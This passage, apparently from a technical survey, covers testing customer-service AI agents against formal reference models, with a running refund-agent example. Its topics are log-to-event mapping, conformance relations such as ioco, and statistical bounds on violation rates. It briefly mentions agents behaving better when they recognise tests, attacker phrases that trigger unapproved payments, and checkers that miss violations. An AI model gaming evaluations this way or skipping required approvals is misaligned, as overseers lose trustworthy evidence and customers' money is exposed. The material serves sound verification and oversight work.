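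The Cedar team found four bugs while attempting proofs, and the refund model has a flaw that comes to light in the same way. It seems obvious that an order's total refunds never exceed $200 unless the supervisor's approval covers them:

$$\mathit{paid}[o] \le \max(200,\ \mathit{approved}[o])$$

The proof fails at `ask_supervisor` because the model lets a later approval overwrite an earlier one. Suppose a supervisor approves $250 and the agent pays it. If the agent then asks about $100 on the same order and the supervisor agrees, `approved` drops from 250 to 100 and the property becomes false, although nobody has done anything wrong. If the second approval came before the payment, the agent would lose permission to pay the $250. The shop might want this, because it allows a supervisor to reduce an approval, or it might want the higher figure to stand. The policy doesn't specify which, and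 the pseudocode implements the first by accident.

A model that forbade every payment would satisfy both properties. The tester should therefore also check that the model allows legitimate payments, such as a $250 refund with approval.

### Replaying past cases

The shop can also run the model on old refunds that supervisors have reviewed. A disagreement may mean that the model is wrong, that the supervisor was wrong, or that the staff follow a rule nobody wrote down. For example, clerks may have always counted the 30 days from the day a customer collected a parcel from the depot. The shop should set aside some of the cases until it has finished correcting the model, because the model's results will match the cases used to correct it.

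Overall agreement is a poor measure, because most past refunds were proper. If 20 of 1,000 old cases broke the rules, a model that accepted every case would still agree with the supervisors 98 per cent of the time. The shop should count missed violations and false alarms separately, as Li and colleagues did, and add invented violations if its records contain too few real ones.

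## Comparing recorded actions with what the model allows

A correct model gives wrong verdicts if it receives the wrong events. The refund model takes events such as `check_identity(B208)` with the result "ok", but the shop's logs contain status codes, error messages and chat. Event mapping turns these logs into events the model can process.

### Turning logs into events

Tool calls are the easiest records to map because they already have a name and arguments. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent action as a record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. Software can copy some of these, such as the type of action, directly from the trace. Others may depend on free text, such as a user's request or a document that a tool returned. A language model fills in those fields, or enters "unknown" if the text doesn't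 contain the answer. A program then applies the rules, and it always gives the same verdict for the same record. The paper's guarantees cover only this last step, because the language model can fill in a field wrongly.

For the refund agent, a mapping error can produce a false pass or a false failure. Suppose the identity service returns `status: completed` whenever a check finishes, and reports in a separate field whether the customer passed. If the mapping treats "completed" as success, the model adds the order to `verified` and passes an agent that refunded someone who failed the check. Or suppose the agent asks a supervisor to approve a $250 refund, and the supervisor types "Go ahead, but tell her it's the last time." If the mapping classifies this as a refusal, the model reports a violation when the agent pays, even though the supervisor approved the refund.

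The model's rules are correct in both cases, so rereading them won't reveal the problem. The shop has to compare a sample of mapped events, including events from runs that passed, with the raw log.

When a value is unknown, the checker can try each possible value and still give a verdict if the result is always the same. For example, the model allows a valid $80 refund with or without a supervisor's approval, so the checker can pass it without knowing whether a supervisor approved. The verdict on a $250 refund depends on that approval, so a person should review it.

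Some mappings also require interpreting the rule. Under the US banking rule Regulation E, a bank that wants written confirmation of an error reported orally must tell the customer so at the time of the report. *CXBench* checks that the agent did this before asking the customer to confirm a draft of the dispute. This gives the checker a definite point in the log, but an agent that waited until just before the draft to tell the customer would pass.

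No mapping can recover an effect that the log doesn't contain. If an agent runs a script, the log may show the command but not every file the script changed. For the refund agent, a payment service might send the money and then time out before confirming it, so the log would contain only an error. If the mapping treats that error as a failed payment, `paid` stays at zero and the model allows a second full refund. The shop can catch this by comparing the log with its bank records. For agents that work directly on a computer, testers can also record activity outside the agent's own log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists AgentSight, a system-level tool for this.

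### AgentPex: a language model reads the trace

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) leaves nearly all of the interpretation to language models. Its tool, AgentPex, converts each log into a standard form that contains the agent's instructions, the definitions of its tools and the messages in order. A language model then extracts the rules that the instructions state explicitly. For an airline's customer-service agent, it found 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of steps. The model also predicts a plan for the customer's task and the state in which the task should end. In further calls, it compares the log with the rules, the plan and the predicted end state.

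The researchers tried AgentPex on 424 conversations from τ²-bench, a benchmark that scores the final database and what the agent told the customer. In one conversation, a customer called Sophia has seven flight reservations and thinks some are mistakes. The agent cancels the two duplicates and gets full marks from the benchmark, but AgentPex flags three problems. The agent says the itinerary "now makes more sense", although its instructions forbid subjective comments. It writes to Sophia and calls a tool in the same message, which the instructions also forbid. And it doesn't look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.

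Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in 58 conversations, and 48 of them (83 per cent) contained at least one such violation. Much of that is probably due to the rule against combining a message with a tool call, which accounted for 449 of the 723 violations that AgentPex recorded for this model. GPT-4.1 broke that rule 29 times and o4-mini never did, but o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times, which matters far more. Newer models have replaced all three, so the counts are mainly useful as an example of how little a total shows about which rules were broken.

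The complaint about looking up the reservations again came from the predicted plan. Departing from a predicted plan isn't necessarily a violation, because the policy may allow other ways to do the task. A reference model avoids this problem by computing everything the policy allows.

People reviewed 13 evaluations in which AgentPex had flagged violations of the writing rules and found no false alarms. They reviewed only two evaluations without a flag, too few to estimate how many violations AgentPex missed. The scores for these rules only weakly predicted whether a conversation passed the benchmark. If we pick a failed and a passed conversation at random, the failed one has the lower score about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Sharma and colleagues don't present AgentPex as a replacement for checking the database, because a wrong entry may leave no sign in the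 conversation.

AgentPex costs about two cents and takes 139 seconds per trace, so a company could afford to run it on many conversations. But some of its checks don't need a language model. A program can check whether a message contains both text and a tool call, and this avoids the disagreements that occur between judge models. *CXBench* uses a program to check the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a judge model to check what the agent told the customer. A run must pass both sets of checks.

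### Bounding the chance of a violation

A program can also work with uncertain facts if the mapping supplies probabilities. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to send two of a user's messages to an outside service. A classifier estimates a 45 per cent chance that the first contains company secrets and a 25 per cent chance that the second does. If the checker uses a 50 per cent cutoff for each message, it treats both messages as free of secrets. But the chance that at least one contains secrets could be as high as 70 per cent.

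In their main example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B, and sends the combined file to another company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the removal fails with probability 0.1. The combined file is sensitive if

$$(A \wedge \mathit{fail}) \vee B$$

If the three facts are independent, $A \wedge \mathit{fail}$ has probability $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the whole expression has probability $0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.272$.

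However, the facts may not be independent. The removal tool might fail only on sensitive files, in which case $A \wedge \mathit{fail}$ has probability 0.1. File B might also be sensitive only when the removal worked, so that the two risks never overlap and add up to 0.3, the highest figure that any relation between the facts can give. A company that blocks transfers with a risk of 30 per cent or more would block this one based on that figure, but would allow it if it assumed independence.

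The exact calculation has to consider all $2^n$ combinations of true and false for $n$ facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that tracks only individual facts and pairs of facts. It can overestimate the worst-case risk but never underestimates it. It took an average of 0.2 seconds on one collection of agent traces and 0.3 seconds on another.

The researchers tested the approximation on traces short enough for them to do the exact calculation. With a risk limit of 20 per cent, it identified every trace of shell commands whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and raised no false alarms. A method that assumed independence identified only 60 per cent of those traces. The researchers generated the probabilities at random and treated the exact worst-case result as the correct answer, so the tests measure the approximation's accuracy but don't show how many real leaks it would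 prevent.

Suppose tests show that the refund agent's mapping wrongly reports a passed identity check at most 2 per cent of the time and an approval at most 5 per cent of the time. If the model allows a $250 refund and these rates apply to that refund, the chance that it broke one of the two rules is at most 7 per cent, however the errors are related. The bound grows with the number of facts. With twenty facts that could each be wrong 5 per cent of the time, it reaches 100 per cent and is useless. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call this their main limitation. They also need to know what each command does to sensitive data, which is impossible to specify in advance for agents that write their own scripts.

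### Four definitions of agreement

Even when every event is certain, a tester has to decide what it means for a trace to agree with the model. In the earlier example of order B208, the customer wants a $250 refund. In a correct run, the agent checks the customer's identity, opens the order, gets a supervisor's approval for $250, pays and replies. To allow replies, the refund model needs an additional `reply` event that the agent may use at any time.

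The simplest definition compares only the final state, here the amount that the shop has refunded on the order. It accepts any actions that lead to that state, including forbidden ones. In an example from *CXBench*, two agents file identical bank disputes, but only one gives the customer a notice that the rules require. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes two runs of an agent that produce the same answer to a question about code. One run searches the code and reads the relevant file, while the other answers without looking anything up.

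If a tester instead required the agent's trace to match the correct one call by call, many good runs would fail, because an agent can often complete a task properly in several ways, as Anand and colleagues point out.

Trace inclusion accepts every trace that the model allows. If $i$ is the agent and $s$ the model, it requires

$$\mathit{traces}(i) \subseteq \mathit{traces}(s)$$

Checking whether the model allows a recorded trace is the right approach for a loose specification, but it has two weaknesses. An agent that does nothing passes, because the model allows an empty trace. And if a customer sends a message that the model doesn't cover, the trace fails the check even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

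Input-output conformance, or ioco, addresses both. It distinguishes inputs, which the system receives, from outputs, which it produces. For the refund agent, customer messages and tool results are inputs, while tool calls and replies are outputs. Brandán Briones, Gerhold and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Quiescence*, state the definition as

$$i\ \mathbf{ioco}\ s \iff \forall \sigma \in \mathit{Straces}(s):\ \mathit{out}(i\ \mathbf{after}\ \sigma) \subseteq \mathit{out}(s\ \mathbf{after}\ \sigma)$$

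$\mathit{Straces}(s)$ is the set of the model's traces, including any periods of silence. $\mathit{out}(i\ \mathbf{after}\ \sigma)$ is the set of outputs that the agent could produce immediately after trace $\sigma$, and $\mathit{out}(s\ \mathbf{after}\ \sigma)$ is the set that the model allows. After any trace of the model, the agent may do only what the model allows. It doesn't have to be able to do everything the model allows, so an agent that always pays in one instalment conforms to a model that also permits two.

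### Why silence counts as an output

Without a further rule, a silent agent would still pass, because an empty set of outputs is a subset of any set. The definition therefore treats silence as a separate output, written $\delta$ and called quiescence. *Towards an I/O Conformance Testing Theory for Software Product Lines* (2015) explains that this rules out trivial systems that never produce any output. The model then has to specify where silence is acceptable. The refund agent may be silent only while it waits for a tool result or a supervisor, or after it has replied to the customer's last message.

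After the identity check and the order lookup for B208, the model allows these outputs:

- another identity check or order lookup
- a request to the supervisor
- a reply to the customer
- a refund of up to $200

The list of allowed actions doesn't include doing nothing, so an agent that stops at this point fails. It doesn't include a $250 refund either, because nobody has approved one.

The four definitions give different verdicts on five traces for this order:

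| Trace | Same final state | Same trace | Trace inclusion | ioco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Opens the order before checking identity, then continues correctly | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Opens the order, then stops without replying | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Opens the order twice, otherwise correct | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Pays $250 without approval | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

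Only ioco gives the verdict the shop would want on all five traces. The unapproved refund passes the comparison of final states because the right amount left the shop's account. If the shop also compared its records of approvals, it would catch this error but would still miss the early lookup. The definitions can't be ranked from lenient to strict, because comparing final states catches the agent that stops halfway, which trace inclusion misses, but passes two traces that trace inclusion rejects.

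A tester can't wait forever to confirm that an agent is silent, so in practice engineers set a time-out. Brandán Briones and colleagues show how to add one to a model that contains no times. They choose a limit $M$, require every output to come before a clock reaches $M$, and record silence if none has come by then. The clock restarts after each event. They prove that a system conforms to the original model exactly when its timed version conforms to the timed model, so testers can write the model without clocks and add the limit afterwards.

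The proof doesn't help with choosing $M$. If $M$ is 30 seconds and the agent sometimes takes 40, a slow run will look like a silent one. Software that runs an agent can often avoid the wait by logging an event when the language model ends its turn. The tester would still need a time-out for an agent that crashes before its turn ends.

### Inputs and outputs that the model leaves out

Suppose that halfway through the refund, the customer asks to change a delivery address, and the model has no event for this. The trace is no longer one of the model's traces, so ioco places no restrictions on what the agent does next or later. *Towards an I/O Conformance Testing Theory for Software Product Lines* explains that a system may react to an unspecified input with arbitrary outputs, and that conformance tests never cover them. The agent could then pay $250 without approval and still conform. Tool results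 are inputs too, so an error code that the model didn't include would have the same effect.

This rule makes sense for a component whose designers promise nothing outside its documented uses, but it is too permissive for an agent that handles money. The shop can fix this by adding an input, `other_message`, which the model accepts in every state. This input only requires the agent to send the customer another reply, so all the conditions on payments still apply. Unexpected tool results need similar treatment. Once the model accepts every input in every state, ioco amounts to trace inclusion with silences recorded, as *Talking quiescence* (2012) points out.

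The agent fails if it produces an output that the model leaves out, such as a call to `send_voucher`, because that output isn't in the set of allowed outputs.

### What a finite number of tests can establish

Passing tests can't prove that an agent satisfies ioco, partly because ioco concerns everything the agent could do after a trace, and each run shows only one possibility. The definition also doesn't cover how often each output occurs, so it can't be used to check the one-in-ten rate in rule 4. A probabilistic extension of ioco also compares frequencies.

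In theory, a finite set of tests can sometimes find every fault. The best-known way to generate tests for ioco repeatedly chooses at random between sending an input, checking for an output and stopping. Simao and Petrenko (2014), in *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco*, note that this will eventually find any fault but gives no sign of when to stop testing. They construct a finite suite that finds every fault under certain assumptions. The tester must define in advance the set of systems that the one under test might be, each with a finite number of states. When a system could either receive an input or produce an output, it must also take the input first.

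Agents may well break this last assumption. If a customer writes "stop, I want to keep it" while the agent is making tool calls, the message may wait in a queue until the agent has finished. The log could then show the message before the payment, even though the agent paid before receiving it. The shop should log both when the customer sent each message and when it reached the language model.

The number of states is a bigger obstacle. Bonifacio and Moura (2019) prove in *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems* that, in the worst case, the size of a complete suite grows at least as fast as $1.61^m$, where $m$ is the number of states in the largest system the tester wants to cover. This expression is about 117 for 10 states and about 22 billion for 50. An agent has far more than 50 states because it can react differently to any change in the conversation so far. Testers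 therefore can't test an agent completely and have to choose which situations to try.

### Why "eventually" can't fail before the end

ioco doesn't close the gap in the refund policy, because an agent that refuses every refund still sends an allowed reply. The shop could add a separate `refuse` event and allow it only when the refund isn't due, but the mapping would then have to recognise refusals in free text. Even then, the agent could pass without issuing a refund by looking up the order repeatedly, since each lookup is allowed and the agent is never silent long enough to fail.

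The shop might respond with a rule that the agent must eventually pay every refund that is due. No unfinished trace can break this rule, since the payment could still come later. A rule such as "identity before order" can be broken before the trace ends, because no later action can make a forbidden lookup acceptable.

Once a run has ended, a program can check whether the payment happened, as SOPBench does when it compares databases. But someone has to decide when a run ends, which could be when the agent closes the case or when the test software stops it after 50 rounds. An agent stopped after 50 rounds without paying has broken the rule "pay within 50 rounds", but it might have paid in the next round. The shop would do better to set its own deadline, for example by requiring the agent to pay or properly refuse within ten tool calls of opening the order. An agent that makes an eleventh call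 without having done either has broken that rule, and the tester can stop the run there.

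## Statistical verdicts for agents that vary between runs

A reference model gives a verdict on one trace, but the shop wants a verdict on the agent. The number of traces needed depends on the rule. One unapproved refund above $200 refutes the claim that the agent never breaks rule 3. To test rule 4, the random one-in-ten review, the shop has to compare frequencies over many refunds.

It often takes only a few runs to refute the claim that an agent never breaks a rule. The four models in the first tier of *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) broke a rule in 22 to 24 per cent of their runs. At a rate of 22 per cent, ten independent runs have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one violation. It is much harder to draw a conclusion about an agent that has made no mistakes so far.

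### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent violates a rule in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If this is below 5 per cent, the clean record would be a surprise, and the tester can rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence. The highest rate that $n$ clean runs leave open is therefore the solution of $(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05$, which is

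$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean runs | Highest violation rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 3 million | One in a million |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer for all but the first row. Each tenfold reduction in the rate takes ten times as many runs, which soon becomes expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 7,605 short agent runs that cost $227 in total, about three cents each, and puts the cost of a complex run at $5 to $15. Three million short runs would therefore cost about $90,000, and three million complex runs would cost at least $15 million.

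Even a low violation rate can be too high for a busy agent. If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, 300 clean tests are compatible with about 100 violations a month, and 2,995 clean tests with about ten. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) raises the same problem for dangerous multi-step tasks, where evaluators test single attempts but the risk comes from repeated attempts. Suppose a fraudster can try 1,000 times, and the shop wants at most a 5 per cent chance that any attempt succeeds. Each attempt can then have at most about a 0.005 per cent chance of success, and showing this takes about 58,000 clean runs.

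The bound also covers only the violations that the checker detects. If the checker catches 80 per cent of them, the true violation rate after 300 clean verdicts could be as high as 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Checkers also raise false alarms. VIGIL, the tool that translates skills into rules, did so on 8 of 80 runs without violations. At that rate, even an agent that never committed a violation would almost never get 300 clean verdicts in a row, so someone has to review each alarm.

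A single violation refutes the claim that an agent never breaks a rule, but a test with one violation can still support the claim that it rarely does. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two possible rates of harmful answers, 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. A clean result on 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. One harmful answer among the 520 still favours it by a factor of nearly 7, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce about five. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, 520 clean prompts favour the lower one by a factor of only 1.3.

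For rare harms, Kaur recommends using tests that better distinguish safe agents from unsafe ones, rather than running more of the same tests. Suppose an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against an unsafe agent and 10 per cent of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack then favours "safe" by a factor of nine. An attack that succeeds 90 per cent of the time against both can't distinguish them. For the refund agent, a simulated customer who knows about the $200 limit and asks for two smaller payments is probably as informative as hundreds of polite ones.

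### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A tester who fixes the number of runs in advance wastes money if the answer is obvious early on. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. The tester chooses two rates to distinguish, for example 0.1 per cent, which the shop would accept, and 1 per cent, which it wouldn't. After $v$ violations and $c$ clean runs, the evidence for the higher rate is

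$$\Lambda = v \ln\frac{0.01}{0.001} + c \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 2.303\,v - 0.00905\,c$$

Each violation adds 2.303 to $\Lambda$, and each clean run subtracts a little. If the shop accepts a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction, it stops and chooses the higher rate when $\Lambda$ reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944$, or the lower rate when $\Lambda$ falls to −2.944.

If the first 326 runs are clean, $\Lambda$ reaches −2.950 and the test ends in favour of 0.1 per cent. Two violations within the first 185 runs end it in favour of 1 per cent. With one violation, the agent needs 580 clean runs in total to pass.

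Passing doesn't prove that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. The test only compares two rates, and 326 clean runs fit the lower one much better. They also fit many rates in between quite well. For example, an agent that violates the rule in 0.5 per cent of its runs has about a 20 per cent chance of starting with 326 clean runs. By the formula for clean records, 326 clean runs rule out only rates above 0.91 per cent. A shop that needs to rule out rates above 0.1 per cent still needs 2,995 clean runs.

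Bhardwaj applies Wald's test to agents. A test of fixed length needs about 100 runs to tell a pass rate of 90 per cent from one of 80 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of failing the better agent and a 10 per cent chance of passing the worse one. Wald's test needs about 54 on average, whichever rate is true. (Bhardwaj gives averages of 52 and 34, but the paper's formulas yield about 54 for both.) In the experiments, the test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, a reduction of 78 per cent. But every agent passed every run, so the test always stopped at the earliest opportunity. The reduction would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails.

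Checking the results after every run is safe only if the statistical test accounts for repeated checks. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers letting an agent act without supervision after an unbroken series of approved actions, with the count returning to zero after each rejection. Suppose a shop applied this to test runs and required 299 clean ones in a row, the number that rules out a 1 per cent violation rate. An agent that violated the rule being tested in 1 per cent of its runs would reach that target after about 1,900 runs on average. The bound doesn't apply to a series that the shop picked because it was clean. If people also blocked the agent's bad proposals, the series is partly evidence of how well those people catch them.

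*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a test that remains valid however often the tester checks the results. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the agent complies at most 99 per cent of the time. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and certifies the agent when the stake reaches 20. With bets chosen for the two rates above, each clean run multiplies the stake by 1.0091 and each violation divides it by 10. If the chance of a clean run never exceeds 99 per cent, whatever happened in earlier runs, the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20.

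Here the agent needs 332 clean runs from the start, only six more than Wald's test requires, because the stake is the same calculation in another form. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 8,000 agents whose compliance was exactly at the limit, with 500 runs each. At most 4.71 per cent earned a certificate at any point, whichever of six bet sizes was used.

A sequential test can also be applied within a single run. *E-valuator* (2025) scores an agent's work after each step and raises an alarm when the scores so far look like those of runs that end in a wrong answer. The scores within one run depend on each other, so the test compares sequences of scores rather than treating each score as independent.

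### Testing a required frequency

Rule 4 needs the probabilistic extension of ioco. Gerhold and Stoelinga (2015), in *ioco theory for probabilistic automata*, call it pioco and give the example of a music player that should shuffle its songs with equal probability. A player that nearly always chose the first song would pass plain ioco but not pioco, which they define as follows:

$$i \sqsubseteq_{\mathit{pioco}} s \iff \forall k\ \forall H \in \mathit{trd}(s,k):\ \mathit{outcont}(H,i,k) \subseteq \mathit{outcont}(H,s,k)$$

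A trace distribution assigns a probability to each trace, and $\mathit{trd}(s,k)$ is the set of distributions that the model $s$ allows for traces of $k$ events. The set $\mathit{outcont}(H,i,k)$ contains the ways the agent $i$ could extend the distribution $H$ by one more output, where silence counts as an output. After any behaviour the model allows, the agent's next outputs must therefore have probabilities that the model also allows. If the model and the agent contain no probabilities, the definition reduces to ioco.

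A tester can't observe a probability directly, so Gerhold and Stoelinga base the verdict on two checks. The agent fails if any trace contains a forbidden output, or if the trace frequencies are too far from the expected ones. To limit the chance of rejecting a fair coin to 5 per cent, for example, they accept 42 heads in 100 tosses but reject 38.

The chi-square test is a common way to measure the distance:

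$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

Suppose the refund agent approves 1,000 refunds and sends 70 of them to review. Rule 4 leads us to expect 100 reviewed and 900 not reviewed, so

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(70-100)^2}{100} + \frac{(930-900)^2}{900} = 9 + 1 = 10$$

For an agent that follows the rule, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time and reaches 10 about 0.16 per cent of the time, so this agent fails. It would have passed with any number of reviews from 82 to 118.

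With fewer refunds, the same fault would go unnoticed. If the agent sent 7 of 100 refunds to review, $\chi^2$ would be only 1. The shop needs about 720 refunds for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an agent that sends 7 per cent to review instead of 10 per cent.

An agent that picked exactly every tenth refund would get a perfect score of zero, although it wouldn't be picking at random. Comparing longer traces exposes this, because random picking should produce about ten cases of two picks in a row among 1,000 refunds, and this agent would produce none. An agent could also reach the right total by picking only small refunds, so the shop should compare the frequencies for small and large refunds too.

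### Choices the model leaves open

The calculation is simple because the model fixes the only probability involved, but models often leave some choices to the agent. Suppose the model lets the agent pay in one instalment or two without specifying how often it should do either. There are now four kinds of trace, and the expected number of each depends on how often the agent chooses each option.

| | Observed | Expected if half are paid in two instalments | Expected if 40% are |
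|---|---|---|---|
| One instalment, reviewed | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| One instalment, not reviewed | 540 | 450 | 540 |
| Two instalments, reviewed | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Two instalments, not reviewed | 360 | 450 | 360 |

This agent follows rule 4 exactly, since it sends a tenth of each group to review. But a tester who assumed half the refunds should come in two instalments would get a $\chi^2$ of 40 and fail it. The tester must first find the division that fits the data best, here 40 per cent, and then test the frequencies. Fitting this value from the data also lowers the threshold, from 7.81 for four kinds of trace to 5.99. An agent that reviewed only 42 and 28 refunds in the two groups would still score 10 and fail. With many open choices, finding the best fit becomes a difficult optimisation problem.

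Open choices can also hide a fault. The phrase "approved refund" in rule 4 is ambiguous, and if the model let the agent decide which refunds count, the agent would pass with 70 reviews, because it could have counted only 700 of the 1,000 refunds. A shop that cares about a frequency therefore has to define exactly what the agent should count.

If a company tests twenty frequency rules at the 5 per cent level, an agent that follows all of them still has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one, assuming the tests are independent. Bhardwaj uses a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. With twenty rules, the most extreme result counts as a failure only if an agent that followed the rule would produce a result at least that extreme less than 0.25 per cent of the time. The 70 reviews would still count as a failure.

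The shop could estimate the frequency of reviews instead of asking only for a verdict. In *Uncertainty-aware Exploration in Model-based Testing*, Camilli, Gargantini and colleagues start with a belief about each uncertain probability in a model and update it as test results arrive. If the shop starts with almost no opinion, 70 reviews in 1,000 refunds give an estimate of 7 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 5.5 to 8.7 per cent. The estimate is more useful than a verdict to whoever has to correct the agent, because it shows how far the frequency is from the target.

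Other rules set a minimum instead of an exact frequency, and for these Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". The agent passes if the whole 95 per cent range lies at or above the minimum and fails if the whole range lies below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. If the minimum is 85 per cent and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the range is about 79 to 96 per cent, so the tester needs more runs. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the success rate is still 90 per cent, but the range starts just above 85 per cent and the agent passes.

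Bhardwaj and colleagues combine both kinds of requirement in a contract with three numbers, $p$, $\delta$ and $k$. With probability at least $p$, the agent must get through a whole session without breaking a hard rule, such as the need for approval. It may lapse on soft rules, such as courtesy, but with probability at least $p$, it must recover within $k$ turns whenever the share of soft rules it satisfies falls below $1-\delta$. Breaking a hard rule still counts as a violation in that trace, and $p$ only sets how often a company will tolerate one.

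### Runs that aren't independent

Most of these calculations assume independent runs, but runs in agent tests often aren't independent. Suppose the shop gets its 300 runs by sending each of 30 requests ten times. If the agent either always or never breaks the rule on a given request, the repeats add no information. The shop then has only 30 independent observations, and its clean record rules out rates above 9.5 per cent, rather than above 1 per cent. Real agents fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

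An older result shows how large this effect can be. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites GPT-4o's results on the retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The model solved 61 per cent of the tasks on a single attempt, but only 25 per cent on all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61 per cent chance of success, the model would succeed on all eight attempts only 1.9 per cent of the time. It probably solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Eight attempts at one task therefore reveal much less about an agent's overall success rate than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

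Simulated customers create the same problem. If one language model with one prompt plays every customer, it may always give up after the first refusal. A thousand runs would then contain no customer who argues. A provider's cache can also return a stored reply to an identical request, which makes the agent look more consistent than it is.

The betting test tolerates some kinds of dependence but not this one. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example in which one toss of a fair coin decides whether all the runs succeed or all fail. Each run has a 50 per cent chance of success, but half of the time the test certifies that the rate is above 50 per cent, when it should do so at most 5 per cent of the time. A shop that kept repeating one request could get a false certificate in the same way.

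Dependence also matters if the shop uses a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 6,000 retail and financial tasks to two copies of a small model, Mistral Small 24B, one after the other, and a program checked both. The first copy failed on 39.4 per cent of the tasks and the second on 37.2 per cent. If the failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6 per cent, but both failed on 36.3 per cent, close to the maximum possible. Of the tasks on which at least one copy failed, both failed on 90 per cent.

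When the second agent was a different model from another company, that overlap was still 79 per cent. Part of it probably comes from tasks that are hard for any small model, and part from mistakes the first agent passed to the second. But the overlap was also large in experiments where the agents never saw each other's work. Stronger models would fail less often, but the shop still shouldn't multiply two failure rates without measuring how often both agents fail together.

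### Test customers and real customers

A violation rate depends on the customers as well as the agent. Suppose the refund agent skips the approval with 0.1 per cent of ordinary customers and with 4 per cent of those who ask for two smaller payments. A test with equal numbers of both would give a rate of about 2 per cent. If only 2 per cent of real customers ask for two payments, the shop's actual rate is about 0.18 per cent. If someone then describes the trick on a forum and 30 per cent of customers try it, the rate rises to about 1.3 per cent, although the agent hasn't changed. The shop should report a separate rate for each group and combine them, weighting each by its estimated share of real customers.

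Attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the agent pay without approval. A shop that ran 2,995 random tests would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, while an attacker who found it could use it every time. The bound on the average rate would still be correct, but it wouldn't protect the shop from that attacker.

More runs also add little information if the agent recognises tests and behaves better during them. Kaur points out that all the results then depend on the single policy the agent adopts for tests, so other kinds of test add little too.

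The tester can vary the conditions between runs. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) separates three questions: whether an agent succeeds repeatedly on an identical request, whether it copes when a user rewords the request, and whether it recovers from faults such as time-outs. Repeating one request ten times without faults tests only the first.

Runs without a result can also distort the rate. The benchmark for enterprise agents excludes them but reports how many there were, because excluding them favours a model that refuses to start hard tasks. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' comparisons, 1,365 of 2,000 runs produced no usable reply. If the missing runs were the difficult ones, the rate calculated from the rest would be much too favourable. A cautious tester can also calculate the rate counting every missing run as a violation.

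### Starting again after an update

A count applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. If the shop changes the prompt or the tools, or the provider updates the language model, 2,995 clean runs of the old version do not support a bound for the new one. Adding old results to new ones can hide a fault. Suppose the agent sent 300 of 3,000 refunds to review before an update and 70 of 1,000 afterwards. The new results alone fail the chi-square test, but the combined 370 reviews in 4,000 refunds give a $\chi^2$ of 2.5, and the agent passes.

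As a compromise, Bhardwaj proposes a sequential test that starts from the evidence of earlier runs and so needs fewer new ones. Its error rates hold if the old and new pass rates differ by no more than half the difference the test is meant to detect. That is hard to know in advance, since the shop runs the test to find out how much the rate has changed. The shop can still compare the new runs with the old ones. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90 to 80 per cent, it needs about 215 runs of each version, and it may already have enough runs of the old one.

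Stored traces are also useful when the shop corrects the reference model but doesn't change the agent, because a program can check all the old traces against the new rules at almost no cost. Bhardwaj reports savings of 100 per cent from analysing stored traces, but a new version of the agent has no stored traces until someone runs it.

A provider may also update a model without telling its customers, and a certificate from the betting test won't reveal the change. Bhardwaj and colleagues fed their software 340 consecutive failures after it had certified an agent, and the certificate stayed in place. The software was correct to keep it, because the certificate records that the evidence once crossed the threshold. The shop therefore needs a separate alarm for later changes.

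One option is to watch for changes in token counts, tool use and trace structure. In Bhardwaj's experiments, a test of such features reported changes in 86 per cent of comparisons, although every run still passed. The experiments with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation, so it is unclear how many of these alarms mattered. An alarm is a reason to test the agent again but isn't evidence of a violation.

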